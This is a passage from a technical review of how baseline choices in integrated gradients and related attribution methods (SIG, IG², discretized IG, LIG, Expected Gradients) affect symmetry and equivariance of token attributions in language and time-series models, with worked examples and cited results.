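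Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other recent language models use, adds nothing to the embeddings. Each attention layer instead rotates the query and key vectors, $Qe_t$ and $Ke_s$ in the earlier formula for self-attention, by an angle proportional to the token's position. At the embedding layer, using the same padding vector everywhere then gives a uniform baseline, with no position vectors to match. Position still matters inside the model. If every position holds the baseline vector $b$ and $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

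$$(R_t Q b) \cdot (R_s K b) = (Q b) \cdot (R_{s-t} K b)$$

which depends on the distance between them. For a zero baseline in a model without bias terms, all these scores are zero and the attention is spread evenly. Two copies of a word can still get unequal IG scores, but the model's use of position is then responsible, since the baseline is the same at both places.

### Baselines taken from an inner layer

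Some methods attribute the output to the activations of an inner layer, the vectors computed there. A baseline that is uniform at the input is usually position-dependent at that layer, because the layers below have combined each token with its position and its neighbours.

In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) apply IG in this way to masked diffusion models, which generate text by replacing mask tokens over many steps. They run the model once with the actual prompt and once with every prompt token masked, holding the text generated so far fixed, and use the activations from the masked run as the baseline. They state that the method inherits symmetry preservation unchanged from IG. This is true, but the axiom will rarely apply because their model derives from GPT-2, which adds position vectors. Two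 masked positions therefore generally have different activations, and so do two copies of a word in the actual prompt.

In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences. Both occurrences get large positive scores. Any difference between the scores would partly reflect different baselines, so it alone could not show which occurrence mattered more.

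A token's activations can also change when the input token is held fixed. The generated tokens are the same in both runs, but they attend to the prompt, so their activations can differ after the first attention layer. They can then receive some of the attribution, although their scores would be zero at the embedding layer. In the "channel" example, the prompt tokens' scores shrink in deeper layers, possibly because information moves from the prompt to the generated positions.

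The same issue may affect the vision-language study. Jiang and colleagues apply IG at the first transformer block. If they use the block's output, template tokens after the user's text can have non-zero scores, because they attend to text that the baseline replaces. Template tokens before both the text and the image would still score zero in a causal decoder. The study compares how much the model relies on text and images by summing the absolute scores of each type of token, so the comparison could depend on whether the template counts as text.

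### Averages for each position

A mean baseline can be uniform or position-dependent. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* tests a single vector, the average of all of RoBERTa's input embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of a collection of texts separately at each position gives a different vector for each position.

Padding can make the averages differ between positions even if the texts use words in the same way throughout. Suppose a program pads every text in a collection to 100 tokens, and only one text in ten has a word in the last position. If an average word adds 0.1 to the output of a linear model and padding adds nothing, the mean baseline adds 0.1 at the first position and 0.01 at the last. The word "good", which adds 0.5, then scores 0.4 at the first position and 0.49 at the last.

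For time series, the average at each step is a more natural baseline. Suppose average electricity demand is 30 at three in the morning and 60 at six in the evening, and a model adds up the readings. A reading of 50 then scores 20 at the morning step and −10 at the evening step, which shows how far each reading departs from the usual daily pattern. If the baseline is instead the overall mean of 45, both readings score 5. The total is 10 with either baseline.

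Expected Gradients has a similar effect when it draws its baselines from training texts. For a linear model, it gives the same scores as using the mean vector at each position of those texts as the baseline. *XU-RS* uses 256 reference prompts for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another. To check the resulting ranking, it sets the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and compares the change in the uncertainty measure with the average change for 20 random positions. In a model that ignores word order, zeroing either copy of a repeated word has the same effect, so the test could not justify ranking one copy above the other, even if the reference prompts had produced a large gap between their scores.

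### Edited texts and padding

A counterfactual baseline is a second text that differs from the input in some places. For the input "good food and good service", a user might choose the baseline "good food and bad service" to find out why the model rates one review higher than the other. Suppose "good" adds 0.5 to the rating, "bad" subtracts 0.5 and the other words add nothing. The second "good" then scores 1, while the first scores 0 because it is the same in both texts, however much it adds to the rating.

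Insertions and deletions cause more trouble, because IG compares texts position by position. Suppose the baseline deletes the first "good" and a program adds padding at the end to restore the length:

| Position | Input | Baseline with padding at the end | Score | Baseline with padding at the start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | food | 0.5 | padding | 0.5 |
| 2 | food | and | 0 | food | 0 |
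| 3 | and | good | −0.5 | and | 0 |
| 4 | good | service | 0.5 | good | 0 |
| 5 | service | padding | 0 | service | 0 |

When the padding goes at the end, "and" scores −0.5 because the baseline has "good" at that position, even though "and" has no effect in the model. The scores still add up to 0.5, the contribution of the deleted word. If the padding goes where the word was deleted, that word gets the whole 0.5.

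Sometimes the comparison can be made between outputs instead. Aswal and Hudelot find which facts in a prompt support the right answer over a wrong one by subtracting the attributions for the wrong answer from those for the right one. Because IG is linear, the result is a valid attribution of the difference between the two outputs. The baseline doesn't need to contain an edited prompt, so the words of two prompts don't have to be aligned.

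The input can also contain padding, because programs often pad short texts to process them together with longer ones. These positions have zero displacement from a padding baseline, but their displacement from a zero baseline is the padding vector itself, so they can receive scores if the model uses them. Transformers usually have an attention mask, which marks the positions to ignore, so the output does not depend on the padding and the padding scores zero with either baseline.

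Jiang and colleagues keep the attention mask fixed when they replace the user's text with padding. If a program rebuilt the mask from the baseline tokens, the model would ignore every replaced position and give the output for an empty text, which can differ from its output for padding vectors that it attends to. A mask that switches positions on and off also can't change gradually along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the attributions might no longer add up to the change in output.

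### Zero, padding or mask

Most baselines for text start from one replacement vector. Repeating any single vector at every position gives a uniform baseline for the token embeddings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers still disagreed about which vector to use, mainly over whether the model's output is meaningful at the baseline and along the line from it to the input.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for a baseline of zero vectors because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents no importance. They acknowledged that the zero vector is not a valid input. The zero baseline is still common. *DBR* (2025), for example, uses it to find words that a language model relies on as shortcuts. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* instead uses padding, which it describes as one of the most common references, and generates as many padding tokens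 as the review has words.

Software defaults also determine the baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions with brain recordings of people listening to stories, uses Captum's default baseline for IG. For another attribution method, it replaces every token number with 0. Among the models in the study, 0 stands for an unknown word in Llama-2's vocabulary and an exclamation mark in Phi-2's. The baseline is the same at every position for both models, but a string of exclamation marks is an odd way to represent the absence of text.

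*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compares zero, padding, mask and mean baselines on 4,735 tweets and sentences. Its RoBERTa model measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. One test measures how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, and the other measures how much of the output remains when only those words are kept. The differences between baselines are small, but the mask is consistently the worst. Zero, padding and the mean perform about equally well, and the study prefers zero because the model's output at that baseline is usually closest to zero. Neither test checks whether identical tokens get equal scores, so the results are of little use for comparing repeated words.

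The mask baseline may do poorly because of how RoBERTa was trained. The model learned to fill in masked words, but only about 15% of the tokens were masked during training. If each token had an independent 15% chance of being masked, a ten-token text would be fully masked about six times in a billion. A baseline made entirely of mask tokens is therefore unlike the texts RoBERTa was trained on, even though those texts contained mask tokens.

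Zeros have a different problem in large language models, the distortion that *Jacobian Scopes* traced to the part of the line near the baseline. A common form of normalisation suggests one reason for it. It divides a vector by its root mean square $r$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the embedding, the normalised vector has reached a fraction of about

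$$\frac{\alpha r}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

of its final length. With $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is 71% at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 98% at $\alpha = 0.05$. A 20-step sum has its first point at 0.05, so it misses nearly all of this change. The completeness check would probably reveal the error, but a developer would need many more steps to correct it.

Masked diffusion models may avoid both problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that their training makes the mask vector a learned representation of "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such vector, and according to the paper, they never learned to treat zeros or padding as absence. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, divides text into blocks. During training, each block gets a masking rate drawn uniformly between 0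 and 1, and each of its tokens is masked with that probability. Mask tokens therefore occur at every position and in every proportion.

This is a good argument for the mask as an endpoint, but it weakens as prompts get longer. The chance that training masks all $n$ tokens of a block is $\int_0^1 t^n\, dt = 1/(n+1)$, which is 1 in 11 for ten tokens and 1 in 65 for 64. Each block's masking rate is drawn independently, so the chance for a prompt of two 64-token blocks is 1 in 4,225. Fully masked long prompts are therefore rare in this training too, though far less rare than in RoBERTa's.

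Training uses either the mask vector or a token's vector, never a point between them, although the paper also describes the line from the mask to the actual token as a path of states on which the model was trained. The paper's own standard for a valid intervention is that training must have covered the altered inputs. Occlusion with the mask token comes much closer to that standard than IG does, because it evaluates the model only on texts made of real tokens and masks.

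An autoregressive model can also have a trained replacement vector. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continues training such models while replacing some input tokens with a substitute. A zero vector often made the gradients explode, so the method uses the average of all token embeddings, which made training stable without adding parameters. A developer explaining a model trained this way could use the same vector as a uniform baseline. The method chooses which tokens to replace by their entropy, a measure of how hard they are to predict, so the vector may represent the absence of some words better than others.

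## Methods that build a baseline from the input

Some methods compute the baseline from the input instead of using one chosen in advance. The procedure that computes it determines whether two copies of a word have equal baseline values.

### Masking one word at a time

On the line from the baseline to the sentence, IG mixes every word's vector with its baseline vector at once. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued that such mixtures may form a sentence with a different meaning from the original, or with no clear meaning at all. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) therefore changes one word at a time. The baseline for word $i$, written $\bar{x}^i$, is the actual sentence with a mask token in place of that word. With $m$ for the mask's embedding, coordinate $j$ of the word scores

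$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - m_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)\, d\alpha$$

SIG uses $N$ baselines for a sentence of $N$ words, one for each word. In "good food and good service", the baseline for the first "good" still contains the second, and vice versa. To score a whole word, SIG adds up the scores of the word's embedding coordinates and divides the sum by the norm of all the scores.

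### Does it preserve symmetry?

In an appendix, Enguehard argues that SIG preserves symmetry within a word but not in general. With the other words fixed, the model is a function of one word's coordinates, and SIG is ordinary IG from the mask to that word. Two symmetric coordinates of that word therefore get equal scores if they have equal values in the word and equal values in the mask.

To show that symmetry can fail, Enguehard uses a model that takes two words as input and satisfies $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$. The baseline is $(m, x_2)$ for the first word and $(x_1, m)$ for the second, where $m$ is the mask. Enguehard concludes in the appendix that, because these baselines differ, the two words' scores are equal only if both words are the mask.

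This doesn't follow. If both words have the vector $w$, the baselines are $(m, w)$ and $(w, m)$, which give the same output because $F$ is assumed to be symmetric. Both lines end at $(w, w)$, so each word scores $F(w, w) - F(m, w)$. The scores also agree coordinate by coordinate, because exchanging the two words turns one line into the other and exchanges the gradients with respect to those words. The same argument works in a longer sentence for any two positions that can exchange their whole vectors without changing the output. SIG therefore gives the two copies of "good" equal scores in the review model that adds up its word vectors.

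The negative claim is still true, but for single coordinates in different words. A small calculation shows this. Take two words with two coordinates each, and let

$$F = (x_{11} + x_{21})\, x_{12}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of word $i$ and the model ignores $x_{22}$. Every input value is 1 and every mask value is 0. Swapping $x_{11}$ and $x_{21}$ never changes the output, so they are symmetric variables.

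| Coordinate | IG score | SIG score |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{11}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_{12}$ | 1 | 3/2 |
| $x_{21}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_{22}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

The derivative with respect to either symmetric coordinate, $x_{11}$ or $x_{21}$, is $x_{12}$. Under IG, $x_{12}$ rises from 0 to 1 as both coordinates rise, so its average is 1/2. Under SIG, $x_{12}$ rises with $x_{11}$, because they belong to the same word, but stays at 1 while $x_{21}$ rises. The unequal scores come from grouping coordinates into words. This matters little to most users, who read scores for words rather than coordinates.

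### A word's score is its occlusion score

Enguehard notes that SIG satisfies completeness separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the occlusion score with the mask as the replacement. The integral only affects how this score is split among the word's coordinates, and summing them discards the split. Normalising divides every word's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking either. With exact integration, SIG therefore ranks words in the same order as masking occlusion.

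Occlusion takes much less computation than SIG. For a 25-word sentence, SIG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradients, while occlusion needs 26 model evaluations and has no integration error. Enguehard names computing time as a main limitation of SIG, reporting about five days for 2,000 film reviews with BERT on one GPU, and suggests using fewer steps. But a user who only wants word scores doesn't need the integral.

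SIG also has the same problem as occlusion with redundant words. When two variables tie for the maximum, both score 0, because replacing either one leaves the output unchanged, as in the earlier occlusion results. In the max-pooling review model, where "good" has the largest response of 0.6 at two positions, every word in the review scores 0. The two copies get equal scores, as symmetry requires, but the scores don't account for any of the output. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes more generally that masking one token may make another more important. When words matter only in combination, as in the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$, the scores add up to too much instead. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) contrasts occlusion with LIME, which removes random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes, because the effects of removing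 single words may not add up.

Normalisation can make the redundant case worse. On the line for either copy of "good", the responses tie only at the last point, which is the input itself. Suppose a program uses a 50-step sum that includes this point and sends the gradient to the first tied position. The first copy then scores $0.6/50 = 0.012$ and the second scores 0. Dividing by the norm changes these scores to 1 and 0, so the explanation comes entirely from numerical error.

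### Results for sequential IG

Enguehard tested SIG in 2023 on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. The results for BERT, with the mask as the replacement vector, were:

| Method | Steps | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
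| SIG | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |
| IG | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| SIG | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |

Log-odds and comprehensiveness measure how much the prediction weakens without the highest-scoring 20% of words. Sufficiency measures how much it weakens when only those words remain. The completeness gap is the sum of all scores minus the change in output from a fully masked sentence to the original.

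SIG did better than IG on all three tests, even with about the same amount of computation (10 steps for each of roughly 25 words, against 250 steps for IG). But for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, IG was slightly ahead on log-odds and comprehensiveness. The tests also suit SIG, because they remove words from the sentence, and SIG scores a word by the effect of masking it.

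Unlike IG's completeness gap, SIG's does not shrink with more steps, because the effects of masking single words need not add up to the effect of masking all of them. A developer can still check each word's summed attribution against $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$, but doing so requires calculating the word's occlusion score.

A later comparison was less favourable. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, tested attribution methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their measure of faithfulness perturbs each token's vector in proportion to its score and compares the effect with that of random scores, which count as 0. The averages over the six models were:

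| Task | IG | SIG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Predicting a word from a related earlier word | 2.25 | 1.36 | 3.01 |
| Continuing a biography | 1.78 | 2.55 | 3.67 |

For the second task, eight of the ten methods each have the same results, to four decimal places, for two Gemma models of different sizes. This looks like a copying error, though leaving out either model doesn't change the order of these three methods.

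SIG did worse than occlusion on every task. If the two methods give the same word scores, the gap must come from the implementation. They may have used different replacement vectors or measured different outputs, or SIG may have used too few steps or combined the coordinates in some way other than adding them. The advantage over IG that Enguehard found for SIG with BERT did not carry over to two of these three tasks.

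### A rule for computed baselines

A general rule decides whether a computed baseline treats equal inputs alike. Let $B(x)$ be the baseline that a procedure computes from the input $x$, and let $g$ swap two positions. The procedure commutes with the swap if swapping the input first and then computing the baseline gives the same result as computing the baseline first and then swapping it:

$$B(gx) = g\,B(x)$$

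If the two positions have equal values, then $gx = x$, and so

$$B(x) = B(gx) = g\,B(x)$$

Swapping the two positions leaves the baseline unchanged, so the baseline has equal values there. The axiom's premise that the baseline values are equal therefore follows from its premise that the input values are equal. In a symmetric model, IG then gives the two positions equal scores wherever it is defined.

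The rule also covers inputs with unequal values. If $B$ commutes with a rearrangement that leaves the model's output unchanged, the earlier result for rearranging the input and the baseline together gives

$$e(gx;\ B(gx)) = e(gx;\ g\,B(x)) = g\,e(x;\ B(x))$$

so the explanation is equivariant. The condition that Crabbé and van der Schaar require of a fixed baseline is the special case in which $B$ returns the same baseline for every input.

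Halving every input value or replacing every value with the average of the whole input commutes with every rearrangement, but blurring a time series does not. Suppose the baseline at each step is the average of that reading and its two neighbours, wrapping around at the ends. For the series (1, 1, 4, 0), the baseline is about 0.67 at the first step and 2 at the second. In a model that adds up the readings, the two readings of 1 therefore score about 0.33 and −1. Blurring does commute with circular shifts, so a blurred input is a suitable baseline for a model that has only shift symmetry.

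SIG follows the same rule with one baseline per word, so swapping two whole words also swaps their baselines. The counterexample swaps only single coordinates, $x_{11}$ and $x_{21}$. Making that swap in the first word's baseline puts the mask value in one coordinate of each word, and the result is not the baseline for either word.

### Searching for a counterfactual baseline

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, claim that their method preserves symmetry without requiring equal baseline values. IG² starts from a reference $r$, an example that belongs to a different class from the input. It then moves the input in small steps that bring the model's internal representation closer to that of the reference:

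$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\lVert \nabla L(z) \rVert}, \qquad L(z) = \lVert h(z) - h(r) \rVert$$

Here $z$ starts at the input, $\eta$ is the step size, and $h$ gives the activations of a chosen layer, by default the one before the output layer. The baseline is the point where the search stops. The method then integrates the output's gradients along the search path, from the baseline back to the input.

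The claim holds if $h$ is symmetric. Then $L(gz) = L(z)$ for every $z$, so the gradient at a swapped point is the swapped gradient, and the search commutes with the swap. Each step changes two equal values by the same amount, so they are still equal at the baseline. Equal baseline values therefore follow from the procedure and need no separate assumption.

The reference can have different values at the two positions, because the search uses it only to compute $h(r)$. Zhuo and Ge recommend averaging over several random references, and the scores stay equal no matter how few are drawn. With Expected Gradients, too few draws can give unequal scores, because each draw is used as the baseline.

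Both the output and the layer that guides the search must be symmetric, as Zhuo and Ge state in their definition. To see what can happen when only the output is symmetric, let the output be $x_1 + x_2$, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 1).

- If $h$ is the output itself, the search lowers both values equally until their sum is 1. The baseline is (0.5, 0.5), and each variable scores 0.5.
- If $h$ is a layer with two units that hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, the second unit already matches the reference. The search lowers only $x_1$, the baseline is (0, 1), and the scores are 1 and 0.

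Both cases have the same function, input and reference, so the example also breaks implementation invariance in its usual form. Zhuo and Ge extend that property to require equal representations as well. In a text model that ignores word order, a layer after the pooling step meets the symmetry condition, but a layer before it generally does not, because it holds a separate vector for each position.

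Ties between gradients can make the attributions asymmetric even when $h$ is symmetric. An optional version of IG² changes only the $k$ inputs with the largest gradients at each step. If $h$ is the output $x_1 + x_2$ and $k = 1$, the two gradients tie at every step. A program that always breaks the tie by picking the first variable lowers only $x_1$ and again returns attributions of 1 and 0. The default version changes all the inputs, so it doesn't need to break ties.

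For text, the reported gains are small. On a question classifier, Zhuo and Ge restored words in order of their scores and measured the area under the prediction curve, where a higher area is better. The area was 0.942 for IG² and 0.937 for IG with a zero baseline. When they deleted words instead, where a lower area is better, it was 0.140 for IG² and 0.159 for IG. IG² took 9.8 seconds per question and IG took 0.26.

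### Paths through real words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* keeps an ordinary padding baseline but computes the path from the input. For each word, the method searches the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor, a real word that lies roughly between the word and the padding. It adjusts any coordinates of the anchor that don't fall between the two, moves to the adjusted point, and searches again from the anchor.

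The rule for computed baselines also applies to paths. The search for a path uses only the word's vector, the padding vector and the vocabulary, not the word's position or its neighbours in the sentence, so two copies of a word with the same padding vector follow the same path. The proof that IG preserves symmetry requires equal coordinates along the path but not a straight line, so the copies get equal scores if their positions are interchangeable. The paper doesn't state this result or list symmetry among the method's properties.

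As with IG, a coarse approximation of the integral doesn't separate the copies, because they pass through the same points. The completeness error of discretized IG grows as the search takes more steps, because the path gets longer. Inserting midpoints between the existing points reduces this error, which fell from 4.9% to 1.9% in one of the paper's tests.

The guarantee fails if the anchors are random. For comparison, the paper tests two variants that draw anchors randomly, one from the whole vocabulary and the other from the word's neighbours. Suppose a word appears twice, each copy has a single coordinate with value 1, the padding value is 0, and the model multiplies the two coordinates. If the program draws anchors separately for each copy, and the first copy passes through 0.2 while the second passes through 0.7, their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Drawing one path for each distinct word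 and reusing it for every copy would make the scores equal.

Discretized IG can break symmetry within a word even without random anchors. With the same numbers, if a word's vector is (1, 1) and its anchor is (0.2, 0.7), discretized IG gives the two coordinates 0.75 and 0.25 for the function $x_1 x_2$. SIG would give them 0.5 each. The word's total is 1 with either method.

Whether paths through real words improve explanations seems to depend on the baseline. In Enguehard's tests with BERT on SST2, discretized IG had lower (better) log-odds than IG when the baseline was padding (−0.879 against −0.658), but higher log-odds when it was the mask token (−0.777 against −0.981).

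### The output token's own vector as baseline

To explain one of a layer's output vectors, *LIG* can use the input vector of the token that the output belongs to as the baseline at every position. This own-vector baseline is uniform even though it comes from the input. It always gives the explained token a score of zero for its effect on itself, and any other token with the same vector also scores zero.

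*LIG* fills in the missing score either by the zero-baseline rescaling described earlier or from the attention weight. Let $O$ be the sum of the other tokens' scores with the own-vector baseline, let $Z_{\text{self}}$ and $Z_{\text{other}}$ be the corresponding scores with a zero baseline, and let $a$ be the attention weight that the token gives itself. The two estimates are

$$Z_{\text{self}} \cdot \frac{O}{Z_{\text{other}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O \cdot \frac{a}{1 - a}$$

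A final step multiplies all the scores by a common factor so that they add up to the distance the output vector has moved. In the earlier example, the token's estimated score of 0.45 becomes 0.18, and the others' combined score of 0.3 becomes 0.12.

After rescaling, the token's share of the total is $Z_{\text{self}} / (Z_{\text{self}} + Z_{\text{other}})$ with the zero-baseline estimate and $a$ with the attention estimate. The own-vector baseline does not affect this share, which depends only on the zero baseline or the attention weight.

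Filling in only one token's score can also break symmetry. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens equal weight whatever their vectors are, and the tokens have the values 1, 1 and 4. The own-vector baseline for the first token's output is (1, 1, 1), and the output rises from 1 at the baseline to 2 at the actual input.

| Scores | First token | Its copy | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-vector baseline, nothing filled in | 0 | 0 | 1 |
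| With the zero-baseline estimate | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| With the attention estimate | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

All three positions are interchangeable in this head, and the first two tokens have equal values and equal baselines. Their scores differ because the method adds the estimate for the first token but not for its copy. In most real heads the two tokens would not be interchangeable, because the explained token also determines the attention weights through its query vector.

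*LIG* also compares scores for a whole layer with scores built up from the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. On 1,700 sentences with BERT, the smallest average distance between the two was 0.214 with the own-vector baseline and no estimate filled in for the whole layer, and 0.784 with the zero-baseline estimate filled in. The paper warns against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines. Part of the closer agreement is automatic, because without an estimate both sets of scores contain a zero for the explained token. *LIG* acknowledges that whether either estimate is theoretically correct is still an open question.

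## Measuring and removing asymmetry caused by the baseline

A developer can test whether an attribution method respects a model's symmetry by rearranging the input, computing the attributions again and comparing the two sets of scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this for several methods and kinds of data, including text and time series. Their measure detects asymmetry, but finding out whether the baseline causes it requires a different test.

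### The equivariance score

Crabbé and van der Schaar take the cosine similarity between the explanation of a rearranged input and the rearranged explanation, and average it over the set $G$ of all rearrangements:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{e(gx) \cdot g\,e(x)}{\lVert e(gx) \rVert\, \lVert g\,e(x) \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when it is a negative multiple. It ignores the overall size of the scores, and the rationale is that only their relative sizes matter to a user. If the method satisfies completeness and the model is invariant, ignoring size loses nothing unless the change in output is zero. Both lists add up to that same change, so if they are proportional they must be equal.

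For the product $x_1 x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5), IG gives 0.75 and 0.25. Swapping the two inputs leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so IG gives (0.75, 0.25) again, whereas swapping the original attributions gives (0.25, 0.75). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.6. The set $G$ also contains the rearrangement that leaves everything in place, which has a similarity of 1, so the equivariance score is the mean of the two, 0.8. The score is this high even though one of two interchangeable inputs receives three times as much attribution as the other.

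The review "good food and good service" has 120 orders. Suppose again that each "good" adds 0.5 to the output, the other words add nothing, and the baseline has a word worth 0.4 in fourth place and zeros elsewhere. The similarity then depends on where the two copies of "good" end up:

| Position of the two copies after rearranging | Share of orders | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The second copy is in fourth place | 1/5 | 1 |
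| The first copy is in fourth place | 1/5 | 0.38 |
| Neither copy is in fourth place | 3/5 | 0.72 |

The equivariance score is about 0.71. With a uniform baseline it would be 1.

### Tests on reviews and heartbeats

The experiments used two sequence models, the film-review classifier and the electrocardiogram network described earlier. The classifier reads up to 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the network reads recordings of one heartbeat each. Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated scores for 500 reviews and 1,000 recordings.

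Each heartbeat has only 187 circular shifts, few enough to try them all. The paper mentions random sampling only for its molecules and point clouds and describes the other scores as exact. But the review scores must also come from a sample, because 128 tokens have about $4 \times 10^{215}$ orders. Sampling does little harm here. With 50 rearrangements for each of 1,000 examples, the paper's bound implies that the error exceeds 0.02 less than once in 10,000 times.

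Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed consistently. Gradient SHAP estimates Expected Gradients from a few random draws. Feature permutation is a form of occlusion that replaces each entry with the value at the same position in another, randomly chosen example. On the point clouds, every other attribution method scored about 1. IG and ordinary occlusion used a baseline of zeros, which no rearrangement can change, so the equivariance theorems apply to them.

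The paper shows the scores for reviews and heartbeats only as box plots, but it reports some individual scores for images of clothing, where the symmetry is a shift of the image. In five examples chosen to illustrate failure, the prediction stayed nearly the same after the shift, but the cosine similarity for Gradient SHAP was between 0.06 and 0.21, which means the explanations were largely unrelated.

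Crabbé and van der Schaar blame the random baselines for these failures. But an appendix to their paper lists zeros as the baseline for every method that needs one. If that includes Gradient SHAP, its failures must come from its other random choices. Gradient SHAP takes the gradient at a random point on the line from baseline to input and can add random noise to the input, so two runs on the same input can differ even with a fixed baseline.

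The experiments therefore compare a uniform baseline with random ones. They don't include a fixed baseline that differs between positions, such as an average text or padding that keeps its position vectors, so they don't measure the effect of such a baseline in a trained text classifier.

### When random baselines are symmetric

Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that if IG is equivariant, so is Expected Gradients, but they omit the condition that every rearrangement of a baseline must be as likely as the original. Drawing each token independently from the same list of words meets this condition, as does drawing a real text and shuffling its tokens at random.

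Unshuffled texts do not meet this condition. Reviews often open with "This" or "I", sentences end with a full stop, and padding fills the last positions of short texts. Even if each word had the same frequency at every position, the texts could fail the condition, because "New York" is much more common than "York New". Having the same frequencies at every position is enough for a model that adds up an effect for each word, but in a model with interactions the order of the other words can matter too. For the heartbeats, the condition would require a recording and its shifted copies to be equally likely. It fails if every recording starts at the same point of the heartbeat, because the tall spike then always falls at about the same step.

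A symmetric distribution makes the scores of identical tokens equal only on average over all possible draws. Suppose a model adds up the effects of its words, and the effect of a randomly drawn baseline word has a standard deviation of 0.2. With $n$ draws, the gap between two copies of a word has a standard deviation of

$$0.2\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

The typical gap is 0.13 for 5 draws and 0.04 for 50. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 800 draws. Feature permutation with a single draw per entry has a typical gap of 0.28, which could easily hide the difference between an important word and an unimportant one.

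### Models that are only nearly symmetric

Trained networks are often nearly but not exactly symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on heartbeat recordings and clothing images by replacing the final averaging over positions with a layer that has separate weights for each position. Training one version on randomly shifted examples made its predictions almost invariant, but its attributions still departed significantly from equivariance. In an image network with a strong built-in bias towards symmetry under rotations and reflections, the output stayed almost invariant throughout training, while the gradient lost its equivariance.

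A small function shows how this can happen:

$$F = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01 \sin\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

Swapping the variables never changes the output by more than 0.02. But the ripple is steep enough that the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 0 wherever $x_1 = x_2$. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the whole IG path lies on this line, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 0, even though the baseline is uniform and the model is symmetric for nearly every practical purpose.

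The baseline Shapley value gives 0.995 and 1.005. It uses only the model's outputs, so if two variables have equal input values and equal baseline values, the gap between their attributions can't exceed the change in output when they are swapped. The same bound holds for occlusion. The bound is less useful for long inputs, because a single reading out of 187 may affect the output by less than the model's departure from symmetry.

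The paper reports average equivariance scores for one image network on images from a dataset it was not trained on. IG scored 0.87, and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, scored 0.85. Gradient SHAP scored only slightly lower, at 0.81. Rotations and reflections leave a baseline of zeros unchanged, so IG's shortfall of 0.13 comes from the model, not the baseline. A low equivariance score can therefore be blamed on the baseline only if the model is exactly symmetric.

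The equivariance score adds information to the usual robustness tests. One of these tests, sensitivity, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. For the nearly invariant heartbeat network, Crabbé and van der Schaar found correlations between sensitivity and equivariance of −0.62 for IG and −0.31 for occlusion. Less stable explanations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlations were too weak for either measure to replace the other.

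### Position bias in text models

Since 2025, researchers have measured how attributions in trained transformers depend on position, but they have not isolated the baseline's contribution. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on a task with nothing to learn. Each input was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds and recorded which position had the highest score under each of six attribution methods. Without position bias, each position should have the highest score in 5% of the test sequences.

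Some positions were more frequent than others, and random noise could not explain the pattern. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token of the full-stop-and-comma sequences. IG was more balanced between positions, but it favoured full stops over commas. In BERT, the position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the input.

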